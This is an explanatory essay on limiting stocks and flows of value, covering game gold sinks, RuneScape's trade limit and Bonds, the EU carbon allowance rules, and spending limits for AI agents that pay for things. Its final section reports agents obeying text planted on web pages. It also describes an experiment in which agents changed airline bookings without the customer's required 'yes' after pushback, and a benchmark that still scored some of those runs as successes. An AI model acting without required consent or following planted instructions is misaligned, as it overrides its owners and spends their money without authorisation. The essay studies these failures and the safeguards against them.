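A game company can create gold for free, and most games create some whenever anybody plays. Monsters drop coins when killed, and quests pay rewards. In Old School RuneScape, a version of the fantasy game RuneScape by the British developer Jagex, players can also cast a spell that turns an item into a fixed number of coins. As GamesRadar+'s *Defying the British dev behind their MMO's "casual doubling of our taxes"* explains, this sets a minimum price for many goods. If the spell turns a sword into 1,000 coins and swords sell for 900, players buy swords and convert them until the price recovers. Each conversion adds new coins to the game.

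Sinks have to remove the gold again. In a hypothetical game, the monthly balance looks like this:

| Gold created | | Gold destroyed | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters | 600,000 | Repairs | 450,000 |
| Quests | 200,000 | Travel | 200,000 |
| Loot turned into coins | 200,000 | Houses and decoration | 150,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | Total | 800,000 |

By the stock identity, players' total gold grows by 200,000 a month. If they held 2 million in January, they hold 4.4 million a year later. If the supply of goods hasn't grown and players spend just as readily, prices reach about 2.2 times their old level. Inflation also weakens the sinks. A repair still costs 50 coins, but 50 coins buys fewer than half as many potions as it did a year earlier.

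A sink that takes a percentage removes more gold as prices rise. Suppose a game creates 200,000 gold a month and taxes sales between players at 1%, and the average coin changes hands in one such sale a month. Players' total gold levels off at 20 million, or at 10 million if the tax is 2%. Monthly demurrage at the same rates would produce the same totals, but it would also apply to coins left untouched in a bank.

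Some sinks appeal to rich players' vanity or desire for convenience. In a proposal that RuneScape Guides reproduces, Jagex suggested selling extra storage in nine blocks. The first would cost 1 million coins and the last 500 million, so buying all nine would destroy 888 million. Jagex also suggested a golden kitchen sink for players' houses, made with 100 million coins' worth of metal.

### RuneScape's limit on gifts

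According to Dobson's *Behind RuneScape's 1 Million Subscriber Success* (2007), RuneScape reached one million subscribers in May 2007. They paid $5 a month, and many more people played a basic version for free. Geoff Iddison, then Jagex's chief executive, told BBC News that the company had removed more than 525 billion farmed gold pieces during 2007. He valued the gold at over $2.6 million, about $5 per million pieces.

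Gold farmers in RuneScape delivered orders by meeting customers in the game and handing over gold for nothing, so Jagex decided to stop lopsided trades. The fan-run RuneScape Wiki dates the main changes to December 2007 and January 2008. In *Trade and Drop Changes*, Jagex announced that no player could gain or lose more than 3,000 gold through trade in any 15 minutes. It applied the limit first to certain accounts, mostly new ones, because farmers kept replacing banned accounts.

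This was a flow limit, so players could still own as much gold as they liked. Delivering a million gold, which sold for about $5, would have taken 83 hours at 3,000 gold every 15 minutes. Using more accounts didn't help the farmer, because the limit also applied to what the customer received.

Jagex had also closed other ways of passing gold between accounts. Players could no longer see valuable items that someone else had dropped on the ground. When a character died, its belongings stayed by a gravestone that other players couldn't loot. Jagex had already changed the betting duels, the shops and the room where players held parties.

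About a year later, Jagex co-founder Andrew Gower called the effect on illicit sales "a huge undeniable success" in the company's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*. He said botting, gold sales and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had seen, but gave no figures. Many gold sellers had paid for their subscriptions with stolen cards, and Gower thought the resulting fines could have bankrupted the company.

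Players got around the limit with what they called junk trading. Suppose a helmet had an official value of 1 million gold, but its owner wanted 1.3 million. The buyer paid 1.3 million, and the owner added unwanted items with an official value of 300,000 so that the two sides matched. Gower was pleased, because people could make the trades they wanted and the junk gained some value. He said the method didn't help gold sellers, but he didn't explain why. In principle, a gold farmer could have traded a million coins for junk officially worth a million. Perhaps that much junk was too hard to collect, or its price rose once people wanted it.

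### What the limit cost

Ordinary players could no longer give a friend anything valuable, bet large sums in duels or take a defeated opponent's armour. Jagex offered replacements for most of what it had restricted, such as tournaments with prizes and a system for helping others train. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* also raised the trade limit to as much as 30,000 gold for players who had completed many quests, and Mod Mark later announced a maximum of 60,000 in *Trade margin increase*. Quests take effort and are hard to fake in bulk, so they served much the same purpose as identity checks for India's prepaid wallets.

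A blogger had argued in 2007 that games could end gold sales by preventing lopsided trades. The game designer Raph Koster had objected in *Does trading suck?* that a designer would also have to remove healing, grouping and every other way for one player to help another, since people can sell help as easily as gold. Jagex didn't go that far, and its trade limit didn't stop a farmer from selling the password to a whole account with the gold still in it.

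The effect on membership is harder to establish. Jagex expected no benefit, writing in *A Word About Our Updates* that it would "certainly not be gaining money or members". Mark Gerhard, who succeeded Iddison, said in 2014 that RuneScape had declined for years after its 2007 peak and had grown again since early 2011, starting with the vote to restore free trade (Sahdev, 2014, *Thirteen Years After Release, RuneScape Is Growing By Asking Players*). The dates fit the theory that the limit drove people away. But Gerhard also said that every game declines after its peak, and some of the lost subscribers must have been farmers. Some people may also have left because Jagex removed the old Wilderness, an area where players fought and robbed each other, at almost the same time.

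Around 2012, Gerhard, writing as Mod MMG, said in *Mod MMG on RuneScape Micro-Payments* that Jagex had lost "millions of players" and tens of millions of dollars through its measures against bots and gold farming. He included all such measures, among them mass bans in 2011, so the share due to the trade limit is unknown.

Over Christmas 2010, Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and the old Wilderness. More than 1.2 million votes came in, over 91% of them in favour, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Gold farmers also had good reason to vote yes, but they are unlikely to account for such a wide margin.

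### After free trade returned

Jagex lifted RuneScape's trade limit on 1 February 2011. In *Massively's exclusive interview with RuneScape's lead designer Mark Ogilvie* (Engadget, 2011), Ogilvie said the company could now find bots and close gold-selling websites faster. Jagex had also begun wiping the gold from offenders' accounts instead of always banning them, and he said fewer of them reoffended.

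By October bots were a bigger problem than ever. Jagex released an update that disabled the most popular kinds, and Engadget's *RuneScape dev panel highlights incredible success of bot bans* (2011) gives the company's figures. Jagex banned 1.5 million farming accounts on the first day and 7.7 million within the week, and activity in the game fell by 60%. If that drop came only from bots, they had made up more than half of the activity. A tenth of the banned accounts were paying members. If that share applies to the first day, Jagex lost 150,000 subscriptions, or $750,000 a month at the 2007 price.

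The end of the limit probably contributed, since farmers could deliver gold easily again. But bot makers were also improving their software, so the increase isn't a clean measure of the limit's effect. The effect of the mass ban didn't last either. In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Gerhard wrote that bots were back to their old numbers within a year, although Jagex was banning them much sooner.

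In November 2011 Jagex brought back a much narrower limit. Gerhard announced in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that new free accounts could give away at most 25,000 gold a day. They could receive any amount, and existing accounts were exempt. This spared nearly all ordinary players but was weaker against account splitting. A customer could now collect a million gold in a day from 40 new accounts, whereas the old limit applied to what the customer received, so 39 of those accounts would have been useless. Buying a subscription also removed the limit for good, even if the player later cancelled, so a farmer had to pay only once per account to escape it.

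### Bonds, an official way to buy gold

Jagex then tried to take the farmers' customers away. On 25 September 2013 it introduced Bonds, which Mod MMG (2013), in *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, describes. EVE Online's PLEX and World of Warcraft's Token work on similar lines. A sale goes like this:

1. A player with money but little time buys a Bond from Jagex for $5.
2. A player with plenty of gold buys the Bond inside the game, at a price the two of them agree.
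3. The second player exchanges it for 14 days of membership.

The first player now has gold and the second has saved a subscription fee. The sale creates no gold, and all the real money goes to Jagex. Players can therefore use this system to buy gold with real money, but not to turn gold into cash.

A week after the launch, Mod Pips reported in *Bonds* that illicit trades had fallen by 61% in number and 63% in value, and that farmers were putting 81% less wealth into the game. These figures cover only one week and come from the company that sells Bonds. They also can't isolate the effect of Bonds, because Jagex introduced a better tool for spotting suspicious trades at the same time and had just banned tens of thousands of accounts. Farmers may have been waiting to see what would happen. Rose (2013), in *RuneScape's new 'Bond' system deals blow to gold farmers*, later gave the 81% as the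 result of a whole month.

Some players predicted that Bonds would fail because farmers could sell gold more cheaply. Mod Pips, RuneScape's executive producer, replied that Bonds didn't need to match the farmers' price. That is plausible, because buying from a farmer carries risks that buying a Bond doesn't. Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* reported that the company had permanently banned 2,300 buyers in one week, including one with 140 days of playing time, and some websites misused customers' card details. A cautious buyer would pay extra to avoid these risks. Buyers who weren't worried would still choose the cheaper gold, which may be why about two fifths of the illicit trades continued.

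Gerhard later claimed that Bonds and better detection had cut farming to "rock bottom" in the main game. But he said Jagex was only starting to extend its efforts to Old School RuneScape, so some farmers may have moved there. In 2025, GamesRadar+ described the fight against bots in that game as ongoing.

Bonds also gave players a new way to store wealth. Their price in dollars is fixed, so if gold loses value, a Bond should cost more gold. A player could buy Bonds, wait and sell them at a profit. Jagex discourages this by charging players who bought a Bond with gold 10% of its value before they can resell it, and the game destroys the gold they pay. In the first week this removed over 13 billion gold, which implies that players paid to make about 130 billion gold's worth of Bonds tradeable again.

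Sony had earlier opened a gateway called Station Exchange, where EverQuest II players could legally sell characters and goods to one another for real money. *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange* (Koster, 2007) quotes a press report that one seller earned $37,435 from 351 auctions. A gateway like that can replace black-market sites completely, but it also gives people the same reason to farm.

### A tax that buys items to delete them

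Inflation remained a problem in Old School RuneScape. On 9 December 2021, Jagex introduced a 1% tax on sales through the Grand Exchange, the game's central marketplace (MMO Fallout, *OSRS Begins Taxing Grand Exchange*, 2021). The seller pays the tax, up to 5 million gold per item. Jagex had originally proposed 2%.

Some of the tax pays for removing items, which can pile up just as gold does. Players win the best weapons by defeating monsters, and almost nothing in the game destroys them, so their prices tend to fall. The system can use tax money to buy and delete selected items that players offer for sale, as long as it has enough money and hasn't reached that day's quota.

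Most of the tax spent in this way goes back to players. If a sword sells for 100 million gold, the 1% tax on a hundred sales pays for buying and deleting one sword. The player who sells that sword receives 99 million of the 100 million collected, so only 1 million leaves the game. Jagex therefore has to divide the tax between reducing inflation and supporting the price of swords.

The tax was too small to stop the gold supply from growing. On 29 May 2025 Jagex announced that it would double the rate to 2%, citing a steady rise in the amount of gold entering the game. Neither GamesRadar+ nor PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party* gives a total for the gold that the tax has destroyed, so it isn't possible to say how far prices would have risen without it. Jagex's *May Game Health Feedback Response* defends a different approach for the main game, reducing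 the gold and convertible loot that players can earn.

The 5 million cap on the tax favours rich players. At 2%, the tax reaches this cap on a sale of 250 million, so someone who sells an item for 2 billion pays 0.25%. In a mostly joking discussion among players, one suggested a wealth tax that would rise to 50% for owners of the three rarest items.

### What players hold instead of gold

Players who don't trust gold to keep its value look for substitutes, as Keynes expected holders of stamped money to do. Richard Garriott, the creator of Ultima Online (1997), described an early case to Game Developer. His company sold deeds to plots of land in the game for a few dozen gold coins, a price it considered extremely high. Land was limited while monsters kept dropping gold, and players soon resold the deeds for thousands of coins. When gold was no longer enough, they moved the trade to eBay, and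 within two months plots the size of a screen were selling for thousands of US dollars.

Diablo II (2000) limited how much gold a character could carry or store. According to players' accounts, gold was nearly worthless because there was little worth buying with it, so they priced valuable goods in a rare ring called the Stone of Jordan. The ring was useful, small and easy to recognise. Cheaters later found ways to copy it, and players describe inflation in rings much like that in gold. The cap on gold did not limit a player's total wealth, because a character could store more rings.

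Old School RuneScape limits a stack of coins to 2,147,483,647 because its older software can't store a larger number, not for economic reasons. A few items cost more than that, so players can't sell them on the Grand Exchange. A 2026 Jagex post in RuneNation's *GE Improvements* explains that players instead meet in person and pay with platinum tokens, worth 1,000 coins each, or arrange the sale through outside websites. These sales avoid the exchange's tax and expose players to scams. Jagex admits that some people trade elsewhere to save tax, but the tax on an item at the limit is only 0.23%, so the limit itself is probably the main reason. Jagex proposed letting the exchange accept coins and tokens together.

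### Starting again every season

Other games periodically restart the whole economy. In Path of Exile, a new league begins every few months, and everyone who joins starts with a new character and no possessions. Seasons in Diablo III and Diablo IV work similarly. Players therefore can't spend years building up wealth within one league.

When a league ends, players' characters and belongings move to a permanent version of the game, and players keep any decorative items and extra storage they bought with real money. They therefore have little reason to evade the reset, just as holders of digital euros have little reason to evade the waterfall. However, their belongings may sell for very little in the permanent version, because each league adds more goods to it and many players have already left for the next league.

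Players seem to accept resets partly because they know the date in advance and their rivals start again on the same day. New leagues also usually come with new things to do. A beginner's first good find is worth something to other players, which it wouldn't be if veterans had been hoarding for ten years. Not everyone wants resets, though. In GamesMarkt's *Jagex CEO Jon Bellamy on operating a forever game*, Bellamy presents it as an attraction of RuneScape that its world doesn't reset every few years.

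Resets probably affect when players buy gold illicitly more than whether they buy it. On the first day of a league everybody is poor, so a little money buys a large advantage that can last for months. In the final week the same purchase is hardly worth making. A gold farmer who expects this will sell as early as possible, whereas in a permanent economy they could wait for a better price.

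## Emission allowances that could not be carried forward

Between 2005 and 2007, European carbon allowances worth tens of billions of euros lost value much as players' belongings in a seasonal game do when the season nears its end. The allowances traded on a market with daily recorded prices.

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in January 2005, limits the carbon dioxide that power stations and large factories emit. Governments issue a fixed number of allowances, and companies must hold one for every tonne they emit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. A company that emits less than its allowances cover can sell the rest. In Phase I (2005 to 2007), a company that fell short paid a penalty of €40 a tonne and still had to hand over the missing allowances later, according to Alberola and Chevallier's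 *European carbon prices and banking restrictions* (2007). The penalty rose to €100 a tonne in Phase II (2008 to 2012).

Companies could save allowances from one year to the next within Phase I, and could also borrow from the following year's allocation. The only hard deadline was therefore the end of 2007, when unused allowances expired.

### Two countries with an open gate

France and Poland at first planned to let companies carry spare allowances into Phase II, while all the other member states ruled it out from the start. France and Poland dropped the idea while negotiating their Phase II plans, and the European Commission settled the matter on 26 March 2007.

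Governments had a good reason for the ban. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the EU had promised to emit 8% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. An allowance saved from 2007 would have let a factory emit an extra tonne in those years, and the government would have had to make the cut elsewhere, such as in homes or transport. Governments also couldn't know how many allowances companies would save when they were drawing up their plans in 2006.

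The French and Polish exceptions could have undermined the other countries' bans, because companies trade allowances across the EU. Unless France let companies carry forward only allowances it had issued itself, a German company with a surplus could have sold it to a French one, which could have kept it for 2008. Companies could also store value by arranging to buy credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries, which they could use in Phase II.

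### The price of something about to expire

By the last months of a phase most of the emissions have already happened, and the market will end up with either too many allowances or too few. An exact match is very unlikely. If the market ends short, one more allowance saves its owner the penalty and the cost of the allowance still owed, which would have to come from Phase II. If there is a surplus, it is worth nothing. Ignoring interest, this gives:

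**price = probability of a shortage × (penalty + price of a Phase II allowance)**

Suppose a Phase II allowance costs €20. Then a Phase I allowance is worth €60 in a shortage. If companies could carry allowances forward, a spare Phase I allowance would be worth €20 instead of nothing, so the Phase I price would be €20 plus the probability of a shortage times €40.

| Probability of a shortage | Price if allowances expire | Price if companies can save them |
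|---|---|---|
| 100% | €60 | €60 |
| 50% | €30 | €40 |
| 10% | €6 | €24 |
| 0% | €0 | €20 |

The price can exceed the €40 penalty because a company that pays the penalty still owes the missing allowances. The figures in the last column are a little too high, since a surplus carried into Phase II would lower the Phase II price.

Hintermann (2012), in *Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement*, derived a formula of this kind, assuming that companies had no time to cut their emissions. He treats the allowance as a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. His formula fits the Phase I prices well, which suggests that companies were buying allowances partly as insurance against a cold winter or a busy year. If so, the price reflected the cost of cutting emissions less closely than the system's designers had hoped. Uhrig-Homburg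 (2010), in *Dynamic Behavior of Permit Prices*, describes an allowance that companies can save as a strip of such options, one for every future period.

A gift card keeps its full value at the shop until it expires, but an emission allowance can only be used to cover emissions, so its price depends on whether anyone else still needs one. If ten power stations hold 104 allowances between them and have emitted 100 tonnes, the owners of the four spare allowances will accept almost any price, and no buyer has to pay more.

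### From €30 to almost nothing

Allowance prices began at €8 and rose to between €25 and €30. Until the spring of 2006 nobody knew how much companies across the EU had emitted in 2005, the first year. Then France, Spain and the Walloon region of Belgium published their figures, and it became clear that EU emissions had been about 80 million tonnes, or 4%, below the number of allowances issued.

The price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). A 4% surplus had cut the price by 62%. If a Phase II allowance was worth €20 at the time, the formula implies that traders cut their estimate of the chance of a shortage from 50% to 19%. The price didn't fall straight to zero because two more years of weather and economic growth could still have used up the surplus. Zapfel, a Commission official, attributed the episode to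 the "learning-by-doing character of the first trading period".

The next year's figures confirmed the surplus. By May 2007 the Phase I price was close to zero, while the price of contracts for Phase II allowances had climbed to as much as €20, partly because the Commission insisted on tighter limits. Both kinds of allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide and differed only in the years for which companies could use them.

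### Too many allowances, or too short a life?

The price could fall to zero only with both a surplus of allowances and a ban on saving them. In the table, the price is €20 when a surplus is certain but companies can save allowances, and €60 when a shortage is certain, even if they can't. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the fall each factor caused, but researchers have studied the two separately.

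*Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) examines whether the surplus arose because governments handed out too many allowances or because companies cut their emissions when allowances cost €25. Separating the two requires an estimate of what companies would have emitted without the system, which nobody can observe. Other researchers have pointed to unusual temperatures in 2006 and to falling gas prices, which made it cheaper for power companies to burn gas instead of coal.

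Alberola and Chevallier studied how the ban affected prices. In theory, if companies can save allowances freely, the price should rise at about the rate of interest, because traders who expected a faster rise would buy now and hold, pushing up today's price until the gain disappeared. Phase I prices didn't follow this rule. After the crash, France's official exchanges with the Commission about giving up its exception helped to explain the low prices, as did the expected chance of a shortage. In the published version of the study, Alberola and Chevallier also count Poland's decision as a factor.

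This is fair evidence that traders cared about losing the last ways to carry allowances forward, but it doesn't estimate the ban's effect in euros. The analysis also leaves out 21 April to 21 June 2006, so it covers the long price decline but not the crash itself.

Carrying the surplus forward would probably have done modest harm to Phase II. If 2006 and 2007 had each produced the same surplus as 2005, companies would have carried forward 240 million allowances, between 2% and 3% of the roughly 10 billion that governments issued for the next five years. The real amount could have been larger, because a higher price in 2007 would have encouraged more cuts and more saving. Governments also had to decide before they knew any of this, and a surplus of 15% would have been a serious problem.

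### What American power stations saved

The United States let companies save unused allowances in its market for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The Acid Rain Program began in 1995 with a first phase for the dirtiest power stations, and a second phase in 2000 tightened the limit and covered many more. Allowances left over from the first phase stayed valid in the second.

| | EU carbon, Phase I | US sulphur dioxide, first phase |
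|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the first year | 4% below the allowances | 39% below the allowances |
| Could companies save for the next phase? | No | Yes |
| Lowest price in the phase | Close to zero, 2007 | About $70, 1996 |

In 1995 the American power stations received allowances for about 8.7 million tons and emitted about 5.3 million. Relative to the limit, their surplus was nearly ten times as large as the European one, but the American price roughly halved while the European price fell almost to zero. By 1999 the American price was back at around $200. Companies knew that allowances would be scarcer from 2000, so they cut emissions early and kept the allowances they didn't need. By the end of 1999 they had saved over 11 million, which they then used to ease the move to the tighter limit.

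Some power stations would have cut emissions early even without the right to save allowances, because competition between railways had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming much cheaper to deliver. But if those stations could not have saved their spare allowances, they would have pushed the price of allowances towards zero, and no one else would have had a reason to make cuts that cost money.

Saved allowances also lose value if the government stops accepting them. The price of a sulphur allowance passed $1,500 in late 2005, when companies expected much stricter rules. Courts and regulators then rewrote the rules several times, and eventually created new limits that companies couldn't meet with their old allowances. The old allowances had no expiry date, but by 2012 they sold for less than a dollar at the government's auction.

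Expiry in Europe kept the Phase I surplus out of the Kyoto years, as the governments wanted, but it also removed any reason for companies to save allowances. In late 2007, a factory that could have cut a tonne of emissions for €5 had no reason to, because an allowance cost next to nothing. A few weeks later, the same cut would have been worth about €20. Some companies even had a reason to pollute earlier. The owner of a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant could burn coal in December and keep the water behind the dam to use in January. The water then served as a substitute store of value that rules about allowances could not limit. Alberola and Chevallier cite a simulation by Ehrhart and colleagues (2005) in which a ban on saving had much the same result, with too little investment in cutting emissions at first, then a price peak and too much investment in the next phase.

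### A limit on the total: the Market Stability Reserve

Companies could carry spare allowances from Phase II into Phase III, which began in 2013. They carried over 1.75 billion, more than twenty times the surplus of 2005, because a recession had cut industrial output and companies had also covered emissions with about 1.1 billion international credits. By 2015 the price was well below €10, according to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. It stayed above zero because companies could still use spare allowances later, but it was too low to persuade many of them to invest in cleaner plants.

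The EU didn't go back to expiry. In 2015 it created the Market Stability Reserve, a limit on how many allowances are in circulation altogether, which has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission adds up the allowances supplied since 2008 and subtracts those that companies have used. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the result for the end of 2025 as 1,023 million. The total determines what happens next:

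- Above 1,096 million, the reserve takes 24% of the total out of the coming auctions.
- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes whatever exceeds 833 million.
- Between 400 million and 833 million, it does nothing.
- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million allowances for auction.

The floor exists because companies need a working stock of allowances to cover unexpected emissions, much as an AI agent needs a balance to keep running between jobs. The middle band avoids a sudden jump, since without it a single allowance above 833 million would have triggered a withdrawal of 200 million.

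At the end of 2024 the total was 1,148 million allowances, so the reserve took 24%, or 275.5 million. For the year from September 2026 it will take 190.5 million. The mechanism is slow, since a count from December 2025 will still affect auctions in August 2027.

The reserve holds back new allowances that governments would have sold. Companies keep the allowances they have saved, which become scarcer and probably more valuable. A 24% holding charge on companies' own accounts would have encouraged them to get rid of allowances as fast as they could. Governments bear the cost of the reserve instead. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) gives a price of €78.58 for 17 July, at which 190.5 million allowances would have sold for about €15 billion. The real loss is smaller because withholding them should raise the price of the rest.

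When the total is in the middle band, as it is now, each extra allowance that companies save reduces the next year's auctions by one. Each company can still save as much as it likes, but companies as a group can't add to the stock for long.

### Cancelling what nobody owns

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a set limit. The limit was at first the previous year's auction volume and has been 400 million since 2024. The EU has cancelled 3.2 billion allowances this way, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). That is nearly twice the surplus that companies carried out of Phase II. This is also a form of expiry, but it applies only to allowances that no company has bought, so it gives nobody a reason to use allowances sooner.

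In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. It expects them to become scarce after the mid-2030s and wants a larger reserve to release then. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) describes the governments' position, and its *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul* describes Parliament's. The governments and Parliament compromised in October.

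| | What happens to allowances in the reserve |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | The EU cancels everything above 400 million |
| Commission, April 2026 | No more cancellations |
| Governments | No cancellations until the end of 2030, then everything above 800 million |
| Parliament | Cancellation above 650 million from February 2027 |
| Compromise, 20 October 2026 | Cancellation above 700 million, as soon as the law takes effect |

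In July the Commission proposed a wider reform that would change the limit on the total as well. According to Philenews' *Ρύποι*, the reserve would take 12% instead of 24% from 2031 to 2040, and its thresholds would fall by 4% a year from 2029. If the cuts compound, the 833 million threshold would be around 510 million by 2040. Falling thresholds make sense when fewer allowances are issued each year, since a reasonable buffer for a large market would be a glut in a small one. But the lower withdrawal rate would leave more allowances with companies. Negotiators hope to finish early in 2027.

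Parliament approved the October compromise on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but the governments still had to adopt it formally, Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reported. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 and was due to take in about 247 million during the year. If the new threshold was in force by the next cancellation on 1 January, all 647 million would stay in the reserve. Otherwise the EU would cancel 247 million, worth about €19 billion at July's price.

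## Spending limits for AI agents that make payments

The EU's reserve responds to how many allowances companies hold, but developers of payment systems for AI agents worry mostly about money going out. An owner who gives an agent a wallet can lose money if the agent misreads an instruction, repeats a payment after an error or obeys text planted on a web page. As one would expect, the systems on offer in late 2026 mostly limit what agents spend, and rarely what they earn or hold.

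### From the user's approval to the receipt

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now developing it into a standard. AP2 is a set of rules for the messages that the parties to a purchase send one another. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the stage for at most $1,000, and who won't be there to approve the purchase when they go on sale. In version 0.2 it would go roughly like this:

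1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts two "mandates", or signed permissions. One covers the goods and the other the payment.
2. The user reads the terms on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, and approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. The mandates contain the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after a set time.
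3. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant sends the agent a signed order with the seats and the price.
4. The agent signs a final version of both mandates for this order. It sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, which checks it against the user's limits and issues a payment token. The card network may check it too.
5. The agent sends the token and the mandate for the goods to the merchant, which checks that the order meets the user's conditions.
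6. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order, takes the payment and issues a signed receipt.

Spending limits apply in step 4, before any money moves, and conditions on the goods apply in step 5. The user normally takes part only in step 2. But if the merchant or the company holding the card details can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can refuse to continue until the user approves the final order.

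According to *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a guide by the payments company Eco, the payment mandate can set a total budget, a range for the amount of each payment, the allowed payees and payment methods, and the dates on which the agent may pay. It can also allow recurring payments up to a maximum number. A limit on the number of payments caps total spending only if the user also limits the size of each payment. For example, twelve payments of at most $50 can total no more than $600.

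A budget for several purchases is harder to enforce than a price limit on one. Suppose a user allows $1,000 in total, and the agent spends $600 at one shop and then tries to spend $600 at another. Each payment is below $1,000, so whoever checks the second has to know about the first. Farigate, whose software verifies AP2 mandates, records the budget and the recurrence limit but hasn't yet built the running total that would enforce them. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless it has received a rejection, but that rule depends on the agent following it.

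### What the wallets limit

Much of the trade between software agents involves sums smaller than the price of a concert ticket. With x402, a protocol named after the web's "Payment Required" code, a server responds to an unpaid request with a price. The agent pays, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats the request with proof of payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites Coinbase's documentation for uses such as paying for data and other online services. x402 handles the payment itself, so the agent's wallet is the natural place to set spending limits.

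Coinbase lets the user limit how much an agent can spend per call and per session. The agent can pay only services that use x402, and it can't add funds or send money to an address of its choice. But Coinbase's product page, *Agentic Wallets*, advertises skills for funding, sending, trading and earning, so the restrictions probably vary between versions of the product.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets an agent's owner cap its transfers per payment, per day, per week and per month. Circle's example sets these caps at $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. An agent that spent $500 every day would reach the weekly cap on the fourth day, and the monthly cap would limit it to about $60,000 a year. Circle counts spending over a rolling window. If the count restarted at midnight instead, an agent could spend $500 at 23:59 and another $500 two minutes later. The owner can also list the addresses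 that the agent may or may not pay.

In some payments, the agent first approves an amount that another program may withdraw, and the program withdraws it later. Circle's *Custom policies* explains that the full approved amount counts towards the caps immediately, even if the program never withdraws it. Under the example caps, an agent that approves $100 for a $20 exchange therefore uses up a fifth of its daily allowance.

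The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) goes further than either wallet. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes eight checks that run before the software signs a payment. They cover the amount, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether this is the agent's first payment under the permission, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

| Limit | Kind | AP2 | Circle | Coinbase | AESP |
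|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | Flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total over a period | Flow | Life of the mandate | Day, week, month | Session | Day, week, month |
| Number of payments | Flow | Yes | – | – | – |
| Payee | Neither | Yes | Yes | x402 services only | Yes |
| Time | Neither | Dates and expiry | – | – | Hours of the day |
| Minimum balance | Stock | – | – | – | Yes |
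| Maximum balance | Stock | – | – | – | – |
| Maximum earnings | Flow | – | – | – | – |

A per-payment limit counts as a flow limit here because it restricts the movement of money, but on its own it doesn't cap the total spent. Payee lists and opening hours restrict where or when money can go, but not how much.

The expectation holds for all four systems. Each limits spending in several ways, and none lists a maximum for balance or earnings. The only limit on the amount held is AESP's minimum balance, which keeps the agent from emptying its wallet. Four systems are a small sample, and instructions for setting spending limits are unlikely to mention a cap on earnings even if one existed. AESP is the better test because Wang lists every condition an owner can impose.

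The absence is explained by the purpose of these limits, which is to protect the owner, who loses when the agent overspends and gains when it earns. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) goes further and proposes that agents hold their own wallets and pay for computing power with what they earn.

Owners can informally limit an agent's balance by funding it with only a little money, since it can't spend more than it holds. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, advises owners to keep the prepaid balance small until they know that the caps work. This doesn't limit what customers pay the agent. An agent that earned $8,000 a month under Circle's example caps, which let it spend $5,000 a month, would hold at least $36,000 after a year.

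A limit works only if the agent cannot change it, so providers also restrict who can loosen one. Coinbase lets only the user change limits, and Circle asks for a code that it sends by email. According to Cobo's *Spend limits*, the limits in that company's wallet are fixed once the owner activates the permission.

### When a person has to approve

Circle's caps are hard ceilings, whereas AESP sends any payment that the owner's rules don't allow to the owner's phone for approval. If the owner sets a limit of $100 per payment, the agent must ask before paying more. Raising a budget also requires a fingerprint or face scan. A sub-agent's requests go to the owner too, because its parent agent can't approve them.

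Wang concedes that approving requests can wear people down. Someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start to approve them without reading, and AESP doesn't limit how often an agent can ask. Tomašev and colleagues had the same doubt about human checks on large numbers of requests. A higher approval threshold means fewer interruptions but lets larger mistakes through.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) found in an experiment with airline bookings that a written instruction to ask first is a weaker safeguard than software that enforces it. The airline's rules required the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing anything. The simulated customers, also language models, were told to push back once with words such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent changed bookings without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks on gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs on Claude Haiku 5.5.

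Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, withholds the tools that change a booking until the customer says yes. Agents that used it made no unconfirmed changes, but this was guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same test for a yes. In the first Haiku run, the agent without Concordat made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of them because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted. An owner who checked only an agent's final purchase would miss the same kind of failure. When customers cooperated, neither agent made unconfirmed changes, and Concordat made no significant difference to how many tasks the agents completed.

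### What a daily budget blocked in APEX

Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, tested spending limits on agents that pay for data one request at a time. They adapted the x402 pattern to work like UPI, India's instant payment system, but simulated the payments. The spending policy allowed at most $10 per request and $100 per day. They ran each of six scenarios twice with the policy and twice with payment alone.

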